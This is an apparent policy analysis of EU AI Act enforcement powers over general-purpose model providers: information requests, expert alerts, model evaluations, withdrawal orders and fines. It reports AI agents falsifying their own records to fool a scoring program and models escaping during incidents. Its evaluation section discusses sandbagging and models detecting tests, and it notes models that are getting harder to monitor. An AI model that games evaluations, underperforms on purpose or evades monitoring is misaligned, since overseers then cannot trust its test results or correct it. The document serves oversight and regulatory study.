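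The AI Office made this weakness worse in August by asking for legally binding answers mainly from companies it knew less about and sparing those it already talked to. That saves effort only if informal answers are as reliable as formal ones, and they probably aren't, because the Act's penalty for misleading information seems to apply only to answers to a formal request.

Dialogue therefore suits questions about how a company evaluates its models, where officials need explanations and the chance to follow up. It is much less suitable for establishing what happened and when, because the company may have something to hide and the answer may later matter as evidence. To remedy this while keeping most of the benefits of talking first, the Commission could follow an informal conversation with a short Article 91 request asking the company to confirm the most important facts in writing.

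### What signing the Code changes

When a provider has signed the Code of Practice, the AI Office mainly checks whether it is keeping its commitments under the Code. Signatories also send the Office their safety frameworks and a report on each systemic-risk model, so the Office already has much of the information it would otherwise have to request.

In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that providers that haven't signed the Code compare their own measures with the Code's to show where they differ. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. Mätzler reads the August requests in the same way, writing that by then the AI Office expected providers to have signed the Code or to have met the aims of its three chapters by other means.

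Signing the Code therefore tends to bring fewer questions, but it makes some harder to avoid. Suppose a signatory and a non-signatory each take nine days to report a cyberattack by one of their models. The signatory has missed the Code's five-day deadline, and the AI Office can ask why. The non-signatory can argue that nine days wasn't an undue delay. Missing the deadline isn't automatically an infringement, though, because the Commission would still have to show that the signatory had broken the Act itself.

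This could reward companies for making promises, whether or not they keep them, depending on how carefully the AI Office checks. Pandit suggested examining whether OpenAI and Anthropic had honoured their commitments to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. The AI Office is doing roughly that by asking the two companies what they have changed since their incidents. Signing doesn't protect a provider from formal questions once something has gone wrong.

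### Complaints and whistleblowers

The usefulness of an information request depends on how well the regulator knows what to ask. The AI Office has opened three channels that could help it decide: a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, which are companies that build products on someone else's model.

Article 89 of the Act gives downstream providers the right to complain that a model's provider has broken the rules. They must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why they suspect an infringement. They are well placed to notice some problems, such as missing documentation or a model that behaves worse after an update. They are less likely to know about a failed safety test, and they may hesitate to accuse a supplier whose model they depend on.

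Employees know much more, so a whistleblower could tell the AI Office about an incident that never became public, or name the internal document it should request. Insiders also make the penalty for misleading answers more credible. A company is less likely to leave an incident out of its reply if any of a hundred engineers could report the omission.

Whistleblowers' legal protection is uneven. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act, but member states implement that directive through national laws, which offer little to an engineer whose employer is in San Francisco. SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers, but only when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An engineer who reported to the EU's AI Office instead might have no protection under either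 law, even though that office has stronger powers to act on the report.

As of early December 2026, there were no public figures on how many complaints or tips the AI Office had received, or on whether any had led to a formal request.

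## Expert alerts and model evaluations

A provider's answers to an information request are limited by what it knows about its own model, and the AI Office needs evidence from outside the company to check them. Under the AI Act, the scientific panel can warn the AI Office through a qualified alert, and the AI Office can test a model or have independent experts test it. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of such an alert or test.

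### What a qualified alert requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model:

- poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"; or
- meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, in which case the Commission may designate it.

Suspicion is a low standard of evidence. The panel must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain its reasons, but it doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous or that anyone has broken a rule.

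Getting enough votes is harder. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's rules, requires at least a simple majority of all members, which is 31 experts on a full panel of 60. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so any work they do on their own initiative is unpaid.

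Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to take a measure under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. It can pause this period by asking the panel for more information, because the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel replies. The two weeks then seem to start again. For example, if the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the AI Office asks for more test results on 12 March, and the panel supplies them on 2 April, the new deadline would be 16 April. The regulation doesn't limit how often the AI Office can make such requests.

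The AI Office can also meet the deadline with a measure as mild as a request for information. If it closes the alert instead, it doesn't have to give reasons. *Recital 163* of the AI Act describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but the Act's articles don't oblige the AI Office to follow up.

An alert is therefore mainly a way to force a decision. The AI Office can use its powers without one, but after an alert it must either make a decision about the risk or ask for more information. The panel can correct or withdraw an alert if its evidence proves weaker than it thought.

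### What the panel can find out

The panel can't demand anything from a provider directly. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request information. At least a third of the members (20 on a full panel) must authorise this. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, with the same right to pause the deadline, and can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. It must explain a refusal, which it doesn't have to do when it closes an alert.

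If the provider answers, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may see the documents. This protects trade secrets, but an alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 would have to come from experts who haven't seen the documents and must rely on colleagues bound by confidentiality. The Commission also decides whether to appoint a rapporteur, so members working on an alert nobody requested may have no way to seek information.

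The panel has had some influence without issuing an alert. It contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes. The Commission hasn't said whether the panel used the formal procedure or simply made suggestions.

The European Commission announced the panel's appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Hjalmar Wijk, a co-author of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack. According to the Commission, the panel was still discussing the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control on 23 November.

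An alert about the Hugging Face attack would probably have met the standard of suspicion. The AI Office would have learned little from it, but would have faced a deadline for choosing between formal action and continued talks. The panel may have issued an alert without outsiders knowing, because alerts aren't on the list of documents that its secretariat must publish.

### When the AI Office can evaluate a model

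The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model. The AI Office can evaluate any such model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. For models with systemic risk, it can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert about a concrete risk. This second ground requires neither an alert nor an earlier information request.

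The difference matters if, for example, the panel warns that a distilled model below the compute threshold is unusually good at planning cyberattacks. The AI Office can't use the second ground until the Commission has designated the model. The first ground doesn't depend on designation, but it requires an open question about compliance, and the provider of a model outside the class has no duty to test for such risks.

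Neither ground requires evidence that the model is dangerous, since the purpose of the evaluation is to find such evidence. Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives from the member states. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini said, "Blocking a model evaluation is finable on its own".

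The AI Office can evaluate models with its own staff, although its evaluation unit had only 36 people in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Commission can also appoint independent experts from the scientific panel, from a list it draws up after an open call, or through public procurement.

Few people know how to test these models well, and many of them have worked for the companies that make them. The Commission must therefore consider an expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, along with any shared ownership, management or staff. Experts must also declare their interests. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, pointed out that the European Medicines Agency considers its experts' jobs in the drug industry over the previous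 three years. But he proposed letting people come straight from AI companies until August 2028, provided that they ended their current ties, because there are few other candidates. He also proposed barring experts from joining a provider for a year after an evaluation, in case they are lenient toward a future employer, but the final rules don't include that ban.

### What access can include

Article 92 mentions only access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that business customers use, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.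 The table explains what each kind of access would allow.

| Access to | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send the model tasks and read its answers, much as a customer would |
| Source code | See how the surrounding software works, including any filters |
| Model weights | Run the model without the provider's filters, or train it further to bring out hidden abilities |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how the provider runs and protects the model |
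| System state | Inspect and change what is happening inside the system while the model works |
| Whatever employees can reach | Use internal tools and versions that customers never see |

The list is not exhaustive, but the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". For example, an API may be enough to check whether a chatbot refuses to help with poisons, but investigating whether a model hides its abilities would probably require the weights.

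The Commission can set minimum speeds and capacity. This matters because testing an AI agent can mean running it thousands of times for hours, and a slow connection could ruin the evaluation even if the provider never formally refused it. Providers must also remove constraints that would materially impede the work.

The Commission can require a provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could read the test questions might adjust its model to pass them, and the result would then be weak evidence of how the model handles other questions.

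Neither the Act nor the regulation specifies how an evaluation ends. They set no minimum or maximum length and create no duty to publish the findings. A bad result can lead to an order for safeguards. They provide for no closing decision if the model does well, so the provider may hear nothing more.

The AI Office is also working out how to conduct the deepest kind of evaluation. On 27 November it invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over a long period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long such access should last, how to settle disputes about its scope, and when a provider may redact the findings. These questions suggest that the AI Office won't be ready to impose such an evaluation soon.

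### Access to Mythos before the powers began

The best-known attempt to get access to a model came before any of these powers applied. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to share Mythos, one of its most powerful models, after the EU had sought access for months.

Persuasion may have worked here, since Anthropic agreed while it could still have refused without risking a fine. But it may instead have agreed because the Commission would soon be able to demand access anyway. The timing fits the second explanation slightly better, but the company hasn't explained its reasons. It also isn't public what kind of access Anthropic offered, whether the EU then tested the model, or what any tests found.

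Either way, the delay was damaging, because a model can change a lot in a few months and its provider may have released a successor by the time evaluators start work. Today the Commission could set a deadline and threaten a fine, though Anthropic might dispute its authority over any version that wasn't on the EU market.

### What industry objected to

The Commission published a draft of its access rules on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, made the most detailed industry case against the draft in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026).

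CCIA Europe objected mainly that the draft was disproportionate. It argued that the draft gave the Commission unlimited access, when an API should be the preferred method and anything deeper a last resort. It singled out access to everything employees can reach, which it thought went far beyond similar EU laws. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reports that the business association AI & Partners also criticized this standard, saying it would vary between providers because each company gives its staff different access.

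The last-resort argument is right for compliance checks, where Article 92 requires the AI Office to try information requests first. It is weaker for systemic-risk investigations, which have no such condition. An API also shows only what the provider has chosen to make available, and an evaluator may need to examine what the provider has left out.

CCIA Europe's security objection is stronger. A model's weights are among a company's most valuable secrets, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Every additional person with access adds some risk. Logs help a company notice a theft, and the AI Act itself requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect those models against attack. Switching off the logs to comply with one part of the Act could therefore make it harder to comply with another. CCIA Europe suggested keeping the logs and running tests in a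 controlled environment.

The two aims can mostly coexist. A provider could continue to record who connects to its servers and how much data leaves them, without recording the evaluators' questions or the model's answers. The words "to the extent necessary" allow the Commission to accept this. Evaluators could also work on the provider's own machines, without sending a copy of the weights to Brussels. But the regulation doesn't require either arrangement, so whether both aims are met depends largely on the terms of each access decision.

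The final text, adopted on 20 July, met some of the objections.

| Objection from CCIA Europe | Draft, March 2026 | Adopted text, July 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access is too broad | Long list, up to full employee access | Same list, explicitly open-ended, but access must suit the evaluation's objectives | Partly |
| Logging should stay on | Commission may have logging disabled and removed | Commission may have it disabled | Hardly |
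| Providers can't object to an expert | No procedure | Providers may submit reasoned observations | Mostly |
| Experts' security is too lax | Commission takes their security protocols into account | Commission must also assess the protocols, and experts must maintain them | Partly |
| One expert could test several competitors | No ban | No ban, but previous evaluation work counts in judging independence | Partly |
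| Panel members shouldn't be evaluators | Commission may appoint them directly | Unchanged | No |
| One week is too short to contest disclosure of secrets | One week | Unchanged | No |
| Two weeks is too short to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days; CCIA Europe wanted four weeks | Partly |

The Commission thus made concessions on procedure and kept almost all of its access. Providers have a new right to object to an expert, but their observations can end an appointment only if they "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

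### What an evaluation can establish

Tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, it has the skill. If it fails, the evaluators may have given it poor tools or stopped too early, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

One of the examples in Uuk's feedback had this problem. In April 2025 METR tested OpenAI's o3 and warned that its testing setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concluded that METR couldn't have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

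The Hugging Face attack provides more recent evidence that models may act differently because of a test. Wijk and colleagues found that some of the agents falsified small parts of their own records to mislead a scoring program. The falsifications were meant to make the agents look more successful, not less, but an evaluator who took the records at face value would still have got some things wrong. A model that changes its records to raise a score might also change its behaviour to avoid a restriction.

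Deeper access reduces this problem but does not remove it. Evaluators with the weights can train a model further on a task, which makes it harder for an existing ability to stay hidden. They can look for signs in its internal activity that it distinguishes tests from ordinary use, although the methods are still unreliable. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with records of real customer use, which the Commission can request under Article 91.

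Uuk also recommended testing each model with and without its safeguards. Suppose a model refuses 99 out of 100 requests for help with a nerve agent when its filters are on, but gives expert advice every time when they are off. The AI Office could use the first result to judge how well the filters work, and the second to judge what would happen if someone stole the weights or got around the filters. The final regulation doesn't mention versions without safeguards, but its open-ended list of types of access is broad enough to include them.

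One successful attack in a test can justify a stronger enforcement measure, but a hundred failed attacks are only moderate evidence for relaxing one, and they apply only to the version tested, with the tools it had at the time. Evaluators can make a result with no successful attacks more convincing by stating how hard they tried, what access they had and whether the model seemed to detect that it was being tested.

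### No equivalent in California

SB 53 gives state officials no comparable power to demand access to a model, and it creates no expert panel that could call for an evaluation. Large developers must describe in their transparency reports the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they choose the evaluators and the terms. If a summary sent to Cal OES described a worrying test result, the agency couldn't use SB 53 to repeat the test. The Attorney General would have to rely on other powers, such as collecting evidence in a lawsuit.

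## Ordering mitigations, restrictions and withdrawal in the EU

Once the European Commission knows enough about a model to want something changed, it can use Article 93 of the AI Act. The measures the article covers range from supplying a missing document to withdrawing a model from the EU market. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used the article, so its wording and the general principles of EU law are still the best guide to how it would work.

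### What the Commission can ask for

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to:

- (a) take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) add mitigations, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

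Article 53 contains the general duties on documentation, copyright and training content. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. If a company never published the summary of its training content, the Commission can request one under (a) without testing the model or showing that anyone is in danger.

The heavier duties for models with systemic risk are in Article 55, which Article 93(1)(a) doesn't mention. If a provider of such a model had no working system for reporting serious incidents, the Commission could demand the missing facts under Article 91 or fine the provider for the breach. But it couldn't use a compliance measure to make the provider set up the system, although this would be the cheapest and most obvious remedy.

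The drafters may have expected the mitigations in (b) to fill this gap. Mitigations suit a model that gives too much help with poisons, but they are poorly suited to a late incident report or missing records of adversarial tests, which an evaluation of the model might not even reveal. Recital 164, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), describes requests for measures as a general way to enforce providers' duties and makes no exception for Article 55. A court can use a recital to interpret unclear wording, but the wording "Articles 53 and 54" is clear.

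### Is it easier to withdraw a model than to fix it?

On paper, the Commission can request the withdrawal of a model more easily than a mitigation such as a better filter. Before the Commission can request a mitigation, the AI Office has to consult the AI Board, get access to the model and carry out an evaluation that raises serious concerns. For a withdrawal, the Commission only has to consider it necessary and appropriate. The power to withdraw isn't limited to models with systemic risk, so the Commission could in theory use it against a small model whose provider persistently ignores copyright law.

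Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. There is no indication that these tests were a formal evaluation under Article 92. If ENISA found something alarming, the Commission could cite the result in support of a withdrawal, but it would need such an evaluation before it could request a mitigation.

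In practice, the principle of proportionality closes much of this gap. It applies to everything the Commission does, and "necessary and appropriate" largely restates it. The EU courts ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a less burdensome one would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. A provider facing withdrawal because its model explains how to make a nerve agent would argue that a filter on chemistry questions would be enough. To rebut this, the Commission would need evidence that the filter would fail, and the natural way to get it is an evaluation.

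The Commission could sometimes justify a withdrawal without an evaluation. If a provider refuses access to its model, the AI Office can't evaluate it, so the Commission can't request mitigations. Without the power in Article 93(1)(c), a provider could block every safety measure by refusing access and accepting a fine. An evaluation may also be unnecessary if the model has already shown that it can cause the harm, for example if an AI agent has shut down hospitals in two countries.

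The measures in (c) also vary a lot in severity. A restriction could require a provider to stop offering a model's hacking abilities to anonymous customers, which might cost it less than retraining the model under (b). Such restrictions are probably the most useful part of Article 93 early in a case, because the Commission can request them before the AI Office has finished its tests and make them narrow enough to match weak evidence.

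A provider could still argue in court that the condition in (b) is pointless if the Commission can avoid it by choosing a harsher measure. The Commission has the better argument on the text, because the legislature attached the condition to mitigations and left it out of the next line, presumably on purpose. A court would have no ruling on Article 93 to follow. It would probably not require an evaluation before every withdrawal, but it might well expect evidence at least as strong as an evaluation would have produced.

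Providers could also argue from Recital 164 that they must have broken a rule before their model can be restricted, withdrawn or recalled, because the recital describes these measures as ways of making providers comply. The article itself contains no such requirement. The argument would rarely change the outcome, since a provider whose model poses a serious systemic risk has probably failed to reduce that risk as Article 55 requires. It might help a provider that had met all the Act's requirements and discovered a dangerous ability that no known test would have found.

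### The right to be heard

Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a general law on how authorities check products sold in the EU. These rights apply with any changes the different setting requires. Before requesting a measure, the Commission would have to give the provider at least 10 working days to comment. It must then state the exact grounds in its decision, send the decision to the provider without delay, and explain how and by when the provider can challenge it.

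If the matter is too urgent for a hearing, the Commission can act first. It must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. Urgency can be based on health, safety or other public interests that the relevant law protects, so the Commission could use the exception for a wide range of AI risks.

Ten working days is a short time to answer a case about a complex model, but the provider will usually have expected it, having already answered questions and, in many cases, given the AI Office access to the model. Businesses that have built products on the model are in a worse position, because Article 94 gives rights only to the model's provider. A hospital software company that would lose its main supplier, for example, has no right under this procedure to explain how a withdrawal would affect patients. The Commission would be wise to ask such companies anyway, because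 it can't weigh the harm a withdrawal would cause without knowing who depends on the model.

A provider can challenge the final decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. Such cases often take years, and the provider has to comply with the measure in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

### Why a "request" binds

Measures "requested" under Article 93 are effectively mandatory, because Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

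The penalty also helps providers challenge a withdrawal request in court. The EU courts annul only acts that have binding legal effects, and the Commission would have trouble arguing that a request has none when it can fine the provider for ignoring it.

But the Act gives the Commission no way to switch off a model directly, and nothing in Article 93 lets it order internet companies to block one. If a provider still refuses to comply, the Commission's main remaining tool is the fine. For example, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined at most €600 million. If the model in question earns it €2 billion a year in the EU, that is less than four months of the model's EU revenue, and the company might conclude that it is cheaper to pay and carry on.

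Regulators usually respond to continued refusal with a periodic penalty, a sum that grows each day. The Digital Services Act expressly provides for one. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount of a fine, but doesn't list one among the penalties the Commission can impose. The words may be left over from an earlier draft or copied from another law. Without that power, the Commission would have to fine the company again for continuing to refuse, with new preliminary findings and a new opportunity to respond each time.

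### Emergency orders

The implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, which also contains the rules on access for evaluators, provides for interim measures. These are urgent orders that the Commission can make before it has decided a case. Under Article 5(3) of the regulation, it can issue one if:

- there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects;
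- the risk makes the matter urgent;
- the evidence supports a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first look to have broken the Act;
- the Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings, the stage of a case that can end in a fine.

An interim measure can even keep a model off the market. For example, a company might announce a new model for release on Monday, and an employee might tell the AI Office on Friday that the company skipped its assessment of biological risks because early results looked bad. The Commission could block the release over the weekend and investigate afterwards. The tip would have to be credible, but the Commission wouldn't have to prove the infringement first.

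This power targets a provider's conduct, so danger alone isn't enough to use it. If a provider had done all the required tests and an outside researcher then discovered a serious risk, the Commission would struggle to find even a prima facie infringement. It would have to request a restriction under Article 93(1)(c), which doesn't require an infringement.

The limit on timing is strange because, read literally, Article 5(3) removes the power once the Commission opens proceedings, when it is likely to have more evidence. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act allow interim measures while a case is under way. The drafters may only have wanted to make clear that the Commission needn't wait for proceedings. But the text uses the word "before", and a provider under formal investigation would certainly rely on that wording.

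The table compares an interim measure with a restriction or withdrawal under the Act itself.

| | Article 93(1)(c) of the Act | Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Must the provider seem to have broken a rule? | Not according to the article | Yes |
| Must the matter be urgent? | No | Yes |
| Hearing beforehand | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | Not mentioned, but Article 94 of the Act probably applies |
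| Available during formal proceedings? | Yes | Not on a literal reading |
| Does the Act list a fine for ignoring it? | Yes | No |

The last row could cause the most trouble because Article 101's list of punishable breaches doesn't mention interim measures, which come from a different regulation. The Commission could fine the provider for the original infringement if it later proves one, but a separate fine for defying the interim order would require reading the list broadly.

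### Did the Commission have the right to create this power?

The Act does not mention interim measures against providers of general-purpose models. They appear only in the implementing regulation, which the Commission wrote, and such a regulation can fill in the details of a law but not add to it. During the consultation, the trade association CCIA Europe (2026) told the Commission that Article 5(3) went too far and should be removed. It argued that existing laws allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that stopping a model could disrupt a broad range of products built on it.

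The regulation cites two provisions of the Act as its legal basis, but neither clearly supports an order keeping a product off the market. Article 92(6) concerns the arrangements for evaluations. Article 101(6) requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Such an order is hard to describe as a procedural safeguard. It isn't obviously an arrangement for fine proceedings either, especially as the Commission can make it only before those proceedings begin. None of the regulation's recitals explains the power.

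Other EU laws also weaken the case that the Commission can order interim measures under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the main competition regulation all expressly authorise such measures, which suggests that the legislature grants this power explicitly when it intends to.

The Commission's best precedent for suspending a model is the *Camera Care* case of 1980. The competition regulation then in force didn't mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them anyway, because a decision ending an infringement might otherwise come too late to be effective. By the same reasoning, the Commission could argue that a power to withdraw a model includes a power to suspend it. However, the Court required interim measures to be temporary, go no further than necessary and respect the company's procedural rights. Article 5(3)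 sets no time limit and doesn't mention a hearing.

CCIA Europe asked the Commission, if it kept the power, to add the hearing rights in Article 18 and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission did neither. Leaving out the hearing rights matters less than leaving out the evidence requirement, because Article 94 of the Act already gives providers those rights and the implementing regulation couldn't remove them.

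A provider that challenged an interim measure would have a good chance of getting Article 5(3) annulled. The *Camera Care* argument is serious, but it would be more convincing if the Commission had based the power on Article 93 and given it an end date. As of early December 2026, no court had considered the question.

Losing Article 5(3) might not weaken the Commission much. Article 93(1)(c) already lets it request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and the urgency exception in Article 18 lets it do so without waiting for a hearing. That route is based directly on the Act, doesn't require a prima facie finding of infringement, and carries a clear fine for refusal. In an emergency, the Commission would be safer using Article 93 than Article 5(3).

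### What withdrawal and recall mean for a model

These terms come from EU product law for physical goods. If a toy contains a dangerous magnet, the authorities can restrict its sale, for instance to older children. Withdrawal stops shops and wholesalers from selling it, and recall gets it back from families who have already bought it. The AI Act adapts the last two terms to AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available, and recall means returning a system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Act has no equivalent definitions for models, so the Commission and the courts will have to work by analogy.

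The effect of these measures depends on where the model runs. Most of the best-known commercial models are hosted, meaning they run on servers the provider controls and customers reach them over the internet. Other providers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the provider's involvement.

| Measure | Hosted model | Model with published weights |
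|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Limit the model to vetted customers, or switch off some tools or abilities in the EU | Limit the provider's own service; little effect on people with copies |
| Withdrawal | Stop offering the model to customers in the EU | Take down the official download and stop supplying the model to hosting companies |
| Recall | Cut off existing customers and disable any copies on their own servers | Ask people to delete their copies, with no way to make them |

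For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same. The model runs on the provider's servers, so a provider that stops supplying it in the EU also takes it away from existing users. The difference matters mainly where a large customer, such as a bank, runs a copy on its own machines under contract. The Commission could also ask for a gradual withdrawal that closes the model to new customers immediately and gives existing ones a few months to switch.

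Users can lose a hosted model very quickly. Cornelißen cites the American block on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as an example, and advises software developers to build their products so that switching models requires only a configuration change. This is good advice, and it would also make the Commission's choice easier, because a withdrawal does less damage when customers can move to another model.

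Published weights can't be recalled effectively. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download it in less than two hours and copy it freely. The provider usually doesn't know who has copies and can't disable them. Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission can't use it against a person who keeps a copy at home.

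The right to be heard makes withdrawing a downloadable model less effective. If news of a planned withdrawal leaks during the 10 working days in which the provider can comment, people have up to two weeks to download the model. The Commission would have a strong case for using the urgency exception, but even an immediate decision would not affect copies people had already made.

CCIA Europe warned that interim measures could be "technically unworkable, especially for open-source models". This is true once the weights are public, but before then a measure is as workable as for any other model, because the provider has the only copy and just has to withhold it. A regulator worried about an open-weight model therefore needs to act before release, when its legal position is weakest. It would have to show that the Act already covers the model, and an interim measure would also require an apparent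 infringement by a company that may not have placed anything on the market yet.

Withdrawing a model after its weights are public can still reduce its use. It would end official updates and technical support, and reputable hosting companies would probably stop offering the model. Many casual users would lose access or switch to something else. But the people most determined to misuse the model would keep their copies, and a provider could fairly argue that withdrawal is disproportionate if it leaves the main danger in place.

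### How the Commission sets a fine

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- ignored a request for documents or information, or given an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- refused access to a model for an evaluation.

The Commission must show intent or negligence to fine a company, so it can't fine one that took every reasonable precaution but broke a rule anyway. It could still request measures from that company under Article 93, which contains no fault requirement.

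The maximum fine for any infringement listed in Article 101 is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some commentary gives a lower maximum for failures to provide information, possibly because of confusion with Article 99, which sets a limit of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for giving false information to national authorities.

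The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. Above that point, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The maximum fine can be a much larger share of turnover for small companies. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of that amount. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate. It must also take account of the provider's commitments, including those under the Code of Practice, so signing the Code may reduce a fine.

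Because the maximum fine depends on the preceding year's turnover, it can change sharply in an industry that grows this fast. Suppose a company's turnover rises from €5 billion in 2025 to €20 billion in 2026. If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, the maximum fine is €150 million for a decision on 31 December 2026 and €600 million for one made the next day.

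Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider can then ask to see the file. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can ask for more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

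The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, or five years from the end of a continuing breach. Each formal step in the investigation, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. For example, if a provider gave a misleading answer in October 2026 and the Commission sent it another request about the matter in October 2028, the deadline would move from October 2031 to October 2033. Further requests could extend it to October 2036 at the latest, unless a court case had suspended the period.

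A provider can ask the EU courts to review the amount of a fine. Under Article 101, the judges can cancel, reduce or increase it, so an appeal carries some risk.

### The threat of a recall and the record so far

On 11 September 2026 a journalist asked Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Regnier said that the Commission could evaluate models and request mitigations, and that "in extreme cases and where necessary", it could also restrict, withdraw or recall the models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly over specific incidents.

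Regnier described the powers correctly, but "extreme cases" is a stricter test than the one in Article 93. The remark doesn't bind the Commission, but it suggests that officials see withdrawal as a last resort, even though the Act would let them use it earlier. The Commission was also not close to carrying out the threat, as it had not yet confirmed sending a formal question to either OpenAI or Anthropic.

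Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that three months later the Commission had still "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The article, published on 6 December, also cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January. As of early December, there was no public report of a measure under Article 93, an interim measure or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

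Opening those investigations would start the procedure for a possible fine without restricting any model, and the Commission could still close the case without a fine. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The companies will probably reply that the Act doesn't cover research. They can also point out that the best-known break-ins happened before 2 August 2026, when Article 101 began to apply, and that EU law generally forbids punishing conduct under a penalty that didn't exist at the time. The Commission would probably answer that a poor risk assessment is a continuing failure, and that it can fine the companies for any part of it after that date.

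Three nonprofits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain), two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, they call for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. An evaluation would be easy to defend, particularly as the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

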